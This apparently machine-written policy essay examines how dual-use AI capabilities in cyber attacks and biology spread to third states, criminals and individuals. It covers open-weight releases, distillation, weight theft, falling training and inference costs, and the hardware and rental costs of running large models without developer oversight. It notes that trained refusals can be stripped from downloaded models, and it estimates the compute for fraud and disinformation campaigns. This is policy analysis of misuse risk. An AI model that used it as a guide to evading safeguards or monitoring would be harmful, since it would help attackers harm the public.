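# The spread of dual-use AI capability beyond the major powers, and whether agreements can contain it

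## What spreads, to whom, and what containment means

A dual-use AI capability is an ability of an AI system that is useful for both legitimate work and attacks. The usual example is finding flaws in software, since a bank's security staff can use a list of flaws to fix them and an intruder can use the same list to break in. The models with the strongest abilities of this kind come mostly from companies in the United States and China, but the abilities later appear in cheaper models, some of which anyone can download and run. Containment refers to controls and agreements meant to stop or slow that spread.

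If the United States and China agreed tomorrow to restrict their most dangerous models, who else could still get the capability, and when? Assuming such an agreement sets aside the hardest piece of diplomacy so that the rest of the problem can be examined. The assumption is optimistic. By November 2026 the two governments had agreed to little more than further talks and a channel for AI incidents, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

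Some AI capabilities become available to everyone at once, when a company releases a model for public download. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model this way in July 2026. No treaty can recall the copies, so anyone who has one would keep its capabilities. How soon others gain capabilities that exist only on a company's own servers depends on who else can build, copy or steal a comparable model, and on what hardware they have to run it.

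### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The set of models that qualify changes quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of such models since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* places the American model Opus 4.5 at the frontier in November 2025. By the following April, two newer models had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

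Users can reach a closed model, such as Opus 4.5, only through its developer's service. They send text and get text back, but never receive a copy of the model. An open-weight model has learned parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital can run Kimi K3 on its own machines, for instance, without sending patient records elsewhere. People often call such models open source, though the term is a little loose because developers seldom publish the training data and code as well.

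Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans. If a customer of a closed service keeps asking for malicious software, the developer can notice and shut the account. Most safeguards similarly depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and that control is lost once the weights are public. AISI describes the loss as permanent, and notes that anyone who holds the weights can often easily reverse even the refusals trained into a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, adds that websites which host models can take one down. This deters casual users, but determined users find another copy.

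The weights of a closed model could also be stolen, giving the thief a frontier model with no developer monitoring its use. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Uplift is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with AI than with the other means it already has. If beginners with a chatbot complete more of a laboratory exercise than beginners with only a search engine, the difference is the uplift. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, and a military hacking unit may gain little from a model that would greatly improve an amateur's work. Policymakers apply the same reasoning to new releases when they ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies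 already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that each release can look acceptable compared with the one before, even as the total risk keeps rising.

Capability lag is the time from when a capability first appears at the frontier to when a given actor can obtain a model that has it. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. That figure covers only cyber skills, and it varies. In a later British and American test, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 performed better than earlier open-weight models but still far behind the leading American ones.

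The open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, so the lag of a few months was measured while Chinese companies were publishing their best models. If an agreement stopped them, everyone else would have to wait for the next-best publisher, and nobody has measured how long that would take.

### Who might receive it

An attack requires money, hardware, skill, organisation and intent, and a potential attacker may lack any of these. Third states, meaning all states other than the United States and China, are in a very different position from a gang or a lone individual, and they also differ from one another depending on whether they have an AI industry.

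| Recipient | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Third states with their own AI industry | Skill, organisation, a good deal of money | Hardware and money on the scale of the largest American and Chinese projects; mostly, intent |
| Third states without one | Organisation, some money | Hardware and specialist skill; mostly, intent |
| Organised criminal or terrorist groups | Intent, some organisation; criminals often have money | Specialist skill and hardware; terrorists often lack money too |
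| Individuals | A computer, occasionally real skill | Money, hardware, organisation, usually skill, and nearly always intent |

This sorting is rough, and exceptions are easy to find. For example, a state with no serious AI company may still have a first-rate hacking unit.

Unlike the other recipients, states with an AI industry can also supply AI capability. Cohere in Canada, LG AI Research in South Korea and Mistral AI in France all train general-purpose models, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind any of them. Their main limit is scale. Kyle Chan observes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and that the largest computing clusters are in the two leading states. Some of the other states with an AI industry have started to take part in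 another kind of control. In November 2026, nine of them joined the United States in a declaration against, among other things, the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. South Korea signed, but Canada and France are not on the list of signatories in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

A state without an AI industry will mostly want open-weight models for ordinary reasons, such as a medical assistant in a language that no large company supports. Such a state matters to containment because of what happens on its territory. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Chan, argues that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and lack the regulators and police to deal with it, so even a small group could do outsized damage there and across the border.

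Criminal and terrorist groups are in nearly the opposite position, because they have the intent but lack skill, organisation, money and hardware. AI can fill the gap in skill most directly, because a capable model can explain, correct and increasingly carry out technical work. It can partly fill the gap in organisation, since one person can run many AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) where a group once needed staff. Falling prices cover some of the gap in money, but someone still has to buy or rent the hardware. Cheap AI should therefore make the most difference to people who already want to do harm but have so far been unable to, a description that fits some organised groups much better than most governments.

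Actors also differ in what they want. An extortion gang needs a victim who can pay and has no obvious use for an epidemic, but a terrorist group might have one. Criminals will therefore probably matter more in cyber and terrorists more in biology, even if both use the same model on the same hardware.

Individuals are the hardest case to judge because there are so many of them. Almost none intend harm. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about stripping safeguards from open-weight models, which many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do. Their concern is the motivated few, and a measure may stop nearly everyone else without stopping them.

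Qi stresses that models, talent, cloud services and tools constantly move between states, companies and individuals. Policymakers who aim a control at only one kind of recipient therefore have to account for supply through another.

### Why cyber and biology

Discussions of containment focus mostly on cyber attacks and biological weapons, although people can misuse AI in many other ways, from faked videos to armed drones. These two get the most attention because a few people could use either to do harm on a very large scale, and a shortage of skill has been one of the things stopping them. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

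The two differ in how much of the attack a model could carry out. An attacker can conduct a cyber attack entirely in software, using code to reach a target computer over a network, so a language model could in principle perform every step. Whether a given model can complete a whole attack against a defended target has to be tested, and researchers can do this fairly directly by running the model in a simulated network.

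A biological attack also requires someone to acquire equipment, obtain regulated substances and carry out difficult laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think these barriers are still serious for a novice. Others put more weight on evidence that models can now supply some of the practical know-how that people used to learn only in the laboratory. The dispute is hard to settle because a realistic experiment could break national law or international treaties. Researchers instead measure how much models help with harmless tasks, and they disagree about how far the results apply to dangerous ones.

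This difference gives governments more places to act in biology than in cyber. A seller of synthetic DNA can check what a customer orders, whatever model the customer has used. In cyber there are few such checks between the model and the target, and once the model has spread, most of the remaining work falls on the target's defenders. This is partly offset because defenders can use the same capability as attackers, and may find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

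Besides chatbots, biologists use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or generate proteins, genomes or other biological structures. According to Bengio and colleagues, most biological AI tools are already open-weight. An agreement limited to the big general-purpose models of American and Chinese companies would not cover these tools.

### Three aims under one name

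Containing AI can mean preventing a capability from spreading, delaying its spread, or limiting the harm after it has spread. These goals call for different measures and fail in different ways.

Preventing spread means making sure that certain actors never get the capability. The usual precedent is nuclear nonproliferation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that this effort took an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. AI models have no close equivalent. Zheng Lefeng, another of Chan's co-authors, adds that they have a low barrier to entry, that their civilian uses are widespread, and that they are distributed commercially, often beyond the state's effective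 oversight.

The policy researcher Helen Toner extends the comparison in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell every year, inspectors would begin with the enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil holds traces of uranium. The regime would grow more invasive and less effective at the same time. She thinks AI is like this, and distinguishes two kinds of policy target to explain why. A government with a frontier target cares about the most powerful systems of the day, and can watch a small number of enormous data centres. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, because the concern is one level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. That level stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls, so the number of people to watch keeps growing.

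The distinction explains why a measure can suit one purpose but not another. Toner regards export controls on chips as useless for stopping someone from stacking a few processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build a world-class cluster. Her case against permanent prevention seems right if costs keep falling, but it applies less to the next two or three years, when a capability may still need hardware that no individual owns.

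Delay is a more modest aim, and it has value only if somebody uses the time. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer," when defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She says developers can lengthen it by holding back open releases for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts sooner. The buffer can also end without warning, even with no new release, if a new technique makes models that are already public much better at hacking.

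Limiting harm assumes that the capability will arrive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes changing what AI systems can do from changing the society that lives with them, and urges more of the second to complement the first. Bengio and colleagues divide the work into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. For a cyber attack, that could mean stronger log-ins, networks divided to confine an intrusion to one part, offline backups, and incident reports that others can learn from. They acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-enabled threats.

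Even with a better AI model, someone still has to install patches in a water company's old control system, and a vaccine designed quickly still has to be made and given to people. These practical limits weaken the hope that defenders with the newest model can always beat attackers with last year's, which Toner accepts up to a point, in some cases.

Much of the disagreement about containment comes from confusing these aims. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a year or two of delay, while their critics argue against them as if they were demanding permanent control. Official statements also blur the aims. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the US-China talks aim at "halting proliferation" to non-state actors, but the main thing agreed so far is an incident channel, which would at best limit the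 harm after something had gone wrong.

Which aim is realistic for each recipient depends first on how long any delay can last, and then on how much it would help. The length of the delay depends on how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper and on what it takes to run a model without its developer. Its value depends on what low-cost models can do in cyber and biology, and on who has already used them. Together, these facts help show what a single government could control, what the United States and China could add by agreement, whether other countries would have to join them, and what defenders should do with the time.

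## Why the same capability gets cheaper each year

The cost of training an AI model of a given quality falls each year, often steeply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

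Training a model to a given capability gets cheaper because chips do more arithmetic per dollar, better algorithms need less arithmetic, and better data lets a model learn more from the same amount of arithmetic. The cost of running a finished model, which is separate from the cost of training it, also falls. These improvements don't help everyone equally, and some require access to somebody else's model.

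### Where the savings come from

Hardware improvement is the easiest cause to measure, and it is slow by AI standards. Pilz and colleagues report that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearly identical figure, a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of computing. At that rate, if nothing else improved, the cost of a model would take about 13 years to fall a hundredfold.

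Better algorithms reduce training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Most language models now use the transformer, a design that replaced the older LSTM. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes experiments that compared the two. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM for the same result at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The saving grew with the size of the training run, so a group with a small cluster may gain much less from a new algorithm than a company with a large one. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, far below the size of a modern training run, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at larger scales.

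Data may matter more than either. The Epoch AI essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold every year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't differ enough to explain a gain that large. Much of it probably comes from changes in training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, and now they filter the text heavily and often generate it with other models.

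Distillation is the clearest case. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another model, the teacher, which is usually stronger. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Part of this saving arises because the usual figures count the student's compute and leave out the teacher's, but whoever trains the student still needs less compute if a suitable teacher is available. A developer can therefore slow its imitators somewhat by cutting off access to a strong closed model, though they can use the best open-weight model instead.

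### How fast training gets cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. They began by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) on a single scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

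Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in how much compute went into them. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

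The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold fall each year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Across all three families, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gets a much higher number by measuring a slightly different quantity, catch-up, which is how much less compute a later model needs to match a capability that an earlier model has reached. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them, and measured how steeply the line fell. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and an average that gave some scores more weight than others was about 60-fold. After considering other research,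 MIRI's overall guess was 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Catch-up is more relevant to containment, since a follower can distil from existing models and already knows that the goal is reachable. But the method is fragile. It relies on whichever model seems to have used the least compute, so an error in one estimate can set the trend. At one score level, it gave an absurd fall of nearly 30,000-fold a year. On the forum LessWrong, where *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also appeared, a commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. A rerun without them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16. The commenter conceded that point but still thought the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, they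 predicted a roughly 13-fold fall for one capability level over the year to September 2026, fairly close to MIRI's forecast.

Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and its author admits that the figure might change from day to day. That seems about right as a summary of the evidence, which supports a rate of several-fold a year well but doesn't support anything more precise.

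All these figures measure compute rather than money. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. If the compute needed for a training run falls sixfold in a year and hardware gets 30% cheaper, the same run becomes about 8.6 times cheaper.

### Who benefits from efficiency

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs need not erase the lead of the richest developers, because greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance each year, including for those who already spend the most.

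One illustration compares a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. A model gains "Capability X" when its performance passes a threshold. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches the threshold first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor's models are well beyond X.

If this is right, a few well-funded developers will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, and governments know where to look for it. The developers can test for it, warn others and use their stronger models to build defences. But none of this stops X from reaching the individual. A lead in performance doesn't necessarily protect anyone either, because an attacker doesn't need the best model if X is enough to do the damage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find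 a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

The lead can also stop mattering on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, which leaves little room to improve. Once the leaders are near a ceiling, further efficiency gains mainly help those behind them.

Expensive models usually reach a new capability first, but there are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, used about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. A specialised biological model could acquire a worrying ability without funding from a large investor.

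The simple version of the argument also assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. But the leading developers have raised their spending quickly, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 three years later. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture and data of GPT-2 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4. Both changes make it harder for others to keep up. However, people can also download models that somebody else has paid to train, which helps them keep up by more than the other two changes hold them back.

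### Putting a number on the delay

For an actor who does have to train its own model, a short formula gives a rough idea of the wait. Let C be the cost of training when a developer first reaches a capability, B the actor's budget, and g the factor by which the cost falls each year. After T years the cost is C divided by g to the power T. The actor can afford it when that equals B, which gives:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

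Suppose the first model cost $500 million and the actor has $5 million. Both figures are illustrative. The actor waits about 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 6, and 1.7 years at g = 16. The table adds a richer and a poorer actor.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Budget of $50 million | Budget of $5 million | Budget of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
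| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

If g is 6, an actor with $5 million, a hundredth of another's budget, waits only 2.6 years longer. The wait depends heavily on g, which is uncertain. At 50, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, the wait is 1.2 years, and at 1, the bottom, it never ends. Cheaper hardware also shortens the wait, from 2.6 years to about 2.1 when g is 6.

The formula leaves out most of what makes training hard. A group with $5 million also needs engineers who can run a large cluster, suitable data, and enough money for small experiments and failed runs before the one that works. These needs lengthen the wait, as does secrecy if the group has to rediscover tricks that the leading companies keep to themselves. The formula also treats g as constant, although some savings may shrink as the training run gets smaller. The wait could be shorter if the group's budget grows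 or someone finds a much better method. The results are best read as the time until training becomes affordable, rather than the time until a particular group succeeds.

### Training a model and using one

Most people who use AI never train a model. They pay for inference, which means running a trained model to get output, and its price has fallen even more visibly. The price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes warns that cheap access to a foreign model does not give a country the ability to train its own, and that the hardware for the largest training runs is still concentrated in a few places. Cheap access doesn't give a criminal group that ability either, but the group may not care as long as the model it can use is good enough.

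Researchers disagree about how fast the price of using AI is falling, mostly because they measure different things. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. According to Gomes, Epoch AI found that the token price for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and level. A factor of about 40 was typical for mid-range benchmarks.

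Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost falls much more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. Many recent models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens at a similar price.

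The periods differ too. Gundlach and colleagues use prices from April 2024 to November 2025, while Epoch AI's data start earlier and may include an unusually steep fall when the market was new. For estimating the cost of an attack, the price of a whole task is a better measure than the price per token, because a model with a low token price can still be expensive to use if it needs a million tokens to finish.

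Even the cost of a whole test can mislead when a model often fails. If one attempt costs $2 and one in ten succeeds, a completed task costs about $20. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer fell about 25-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3-fold on another. AI probably does not get cheaper to use at a single rate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

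The evidence is thinnest for software engineering, the closest of the tests to offensive cyber work. The central estimate is a fall of nearly 5-fold a year, but it comes from 13 data points, which are also compatible with no fall at all.

Part of the fall in price comes from competition rather than technology. Competition forces companies to accept smaller margins, which helps their customers but not someone who runs a model on their own machines. Gundlach and colleagues try to remove this effect by looking only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any hosting company can offer them. After they also adjust for cheaper hardware, an improvement of about threefold a year remains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency gains and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. This only weakly confirms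 the threefold figure, because the main input is Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate.

Meanwhile, the newest capabilities are getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model on their benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best results take larger models and longer reasoning. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A poorly funded attacker may therefore be unable to afford a new capability at first, even when the model is on public sale. If the price of the same performance then falls tenfold a year, a $3,000 task will cost $30 after two years.

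### Why a free download shortens the wait

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months from 2023 to 2025, and have trailed them by about four months since January 2026. These figures average over many kinds of ability, whereas AISI tested only cyber skills. Estimates have varied with the period and method. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about a year, and note that in November 2025 closed models still held most of the highest scores, while open-weight models offered the best value at low and moderate cost.

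In the table, an actor with $5 million would wait 2.6 years to train a $500 million model if costs fell sixfold a year. If a company publishes a comparable model four months after the first one appears, the same actor gets it in four months, and so does someone with no training budget. The publisher has already paid for the data, the engineers and the failed runs, which were the main costs missing from the formula. Users still have to pay to run the model, including for suitable hardware.

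Someone who downloads a model does not learn how to make the next one, so they depend on further releases to keep up. That may not matter if they need only a fixed capability, since one sufficiently capable model is enough.

Because anyone can download published weights, how long an attacker must wait for a capability usually depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish, rather than the attacker's own. Suppose an agreement stopped every developer with $500 million from releasing its weights, but left out one with $50 million that still wanted to. With costs falling sixfold each year, that developer could afford to train an equivalent model after about 1.3 years, and everyone else could download it soon afterwards. If the richest remaining publisher had only $5 million, the wait would be 2.6 years. How long an agreement on open releases delays access therefore depends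 on who is left outside it and how much they can spend.

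## What it takes to run a capable model without its developer

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it takes hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it. Someone without the hardware can use a model on another company's servers. That costs less, but the company can usually see what its customers are doing and close their accounts.

### Five ways to get a capability

| Route | Main cost | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
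|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access to a closed model | A subscription or a price per token | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | A price per token, usually close to the cost of running the model | The host | That host, though the customer can try another |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Hardware, bought or rented | Nobody, on the user's own machines | Nobody, on the user's own machines |
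| Distillation from a stronger model | The teacher's outputs and a training run | The teacher's developer, if the teacher is closed | The same developer, until the imitator has the outputs |
| Theft of weights | The break-in, then hardware | The victim, if it notices the theft | The victim, until the copy leaves its network |

Closed models cost little to use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4, and a million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*. The developer's oversight, rather than the price, deters attackers from using closed models. That oversight can include checks on who the customers are.

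A company that hosts an open-weight model has the same power over its customers, but the model's developer has none. A customer who loses an account can look for a less careful host, and someone who runs the model locally needs no account. Zhang and colleagues point out that local use leaves no records with a provider, which makes misuse harder to trace and therefore harder to deter.

Distillation suits companies better than gangs, because the imitator still has to train a model on another model's outputs. Buying those outputs may cost less than the training. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023 and about a fifteenth of that for the comparable GPT-4.1. A billion output tokens would cost $8,000 at the lower price of roughly $8 per million. A closed developer can see purchases on that scale but may struggle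 to tell them from ordinary heavy use. The student model tends to learn mainly what the outputs cover, so it can match its teacher on some tasks and fall well short on others. Distillation matters most to everyone else when the imitator publishes the student model.

Theft would give the thief the whole model, including anything the developer had held back from customers. The size of the weights helps the defender a little, because a developer that watches its outgoing traffic might notice the transfer. A file the size of Kimi K3, about 1.4 terabytes, takes around three hours to move over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret, so the capability might spread only to that state. If the copy leaked, the effect would be the same as an open release.

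### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. The space they take up is easy to calculate:

bytes for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The division by 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes (GB). Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. At 4 bits the same model needs:

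30 billion × 4 / 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB

That fits on one good gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, for example, has 32 GB, which leaves room for the working memory a model needs to process text. Longer texts need more of it.

Kimi K3 is on a different scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits:

2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB

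The weights alone take up 1,400 GB, so holding them requires at least eighteen common data-centre chips (accelerators) with 80 GB of memory each. Further quantisation would shrink the file, but Moonshot AI already trained the model to work at 4 bits, which captures most of the easy reduction in size.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token. Much of the model consists of 896 sub-networks, or experts, and it uses 16 of them at a time. This design reduces the arithmetic for each token, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed by much, because the next token may need different experts. A user could keep some of the weights in slower memory, but the model would then run much more slowly.

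The number of chips needed also depends on how much memory each one has. Dell lists K3 as compatible with one of its servers that uses Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Eight B300s have more than 2 TB of memory in total, which is enough to hold the weights, but serving many customers takes far more chips. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 for commercial use, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out graphics chips.

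### Renting as a middle course

An actor that cannot buy this hardware can rent it by the hour and load a downloaded model onto it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $4 an hour for an H100, a common 80 GB chip. Cloud companies usually supply these in servers of eight, so an actor that needs eighteen would have to rent 24, at $96 an hour or about $2,300 a day. A cluster of 64 would cost $256 an hour, or about $6,100 a day. These figures exclude storage, networking and the labor of someone who can get a model running across several machines.

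*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the need for compute and expertise concentrates misuse of the largest open-weight models among well-resourced actors. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion. The argument holds for buying the hardware, but less well for renting it, because a criminal group with a few thousand dollars could rent it for a day, though the group may lack an engineer to run the model.

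Renting chips from a cloud company restores some oversight. The company knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, although it may not see what the model writes. It can ask for identification and end the rental. A government that wanted to monitor the use of the largest open-weight models could therefore start with cloud companies, at least until ordinary hardware could run those models.

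### How far behind a single graphics card is

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best model able to run on a single top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the gap might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's four-month average gap applies to those who can run an open-weight model of any size. Its *Data Insights* puts the gap for cyber skills alone at six to seven months. Limited hardware adds to the lag. Someone with a rented cluster has to wait for a company to publish a comparable model, while someone with a gaming card also has to wait for that capability to fit into a much smaller model. The estimate for gaming cards is more than a year old and rests on general benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about how soon a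 small model could carry out a long, difficult attack.

### What someone could do with small models

Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined misuse that requires much less than a frontier model. His January 2026 paper defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, because quantisation and similar techniques let models of that size run on cheap hardware. He collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed to average 35% across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year.

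He then estimated the computing needed for four kinds of campaign, each based on a real case so that its scale would be realistic.

| Campaign | Real case | Assumed AI output | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Ubiquiti Networks, which lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails | 15–30 days |
| Political disinformation | About 65,000 tweets from 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
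| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams that the security company McAfee described in 2023 | One spoken reply at a time | 1–2 seconds per reply |
| Sexual extortion with fake images | DeepNude, an app released in 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

Puri measured how much processing and memory traffic small text, image and speech models used on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. He combined these measurements into a total for each campaign and repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from ranges like those in the table. He multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for tasks he had missed, such as background research on victims, and divided the lower ones by ten to allow for more efficient software.

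Most of the estimated range for each campaign fell within the computing power of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, neither of which was under American export controls. Ten V100s would exceed even the upper estimates for all four campaigns, and Puri says a buyer could get them on eBay for thousands of dollars.

Simple arithmetic shows why so little hardware is enough. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 30 billion parameters, 25,000 emails of 500 tokens each take about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each take about 6 × 10¹⁷. Spread over 15 days, the emails need about 0.6 trillion operations a second and the posts about 0.5 trillion. A V100 GPU can do about 15 trillion a second. The image campaign needs one picture every 29 seconds at its fastest. The voice fraud produces very little output, but the software must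 transcribe what the victim says, compose an answer and speak it within a second or two.

The comparison with a single chip doesn't account for the chip's memory. Puri measured the models at 16-bit precision. A 30-billion-parameter model then needs 60 GB, but a V100 has only 16 or 32 GB, so the largest models in the study would need quantisation or several V100s. Ten V100s would be plenty, so the memory limit affects the single-chip result more than the broader one.

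A more serious weakness is that the study measures whether a campaign is affordable but offers much less evidence on whether it would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns. He cites an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, but his evidence on targeted phishing comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. The email scenario also assumes that the attacker already controls the company accounts needed for the fraud, though getting into them may well be the hard part.

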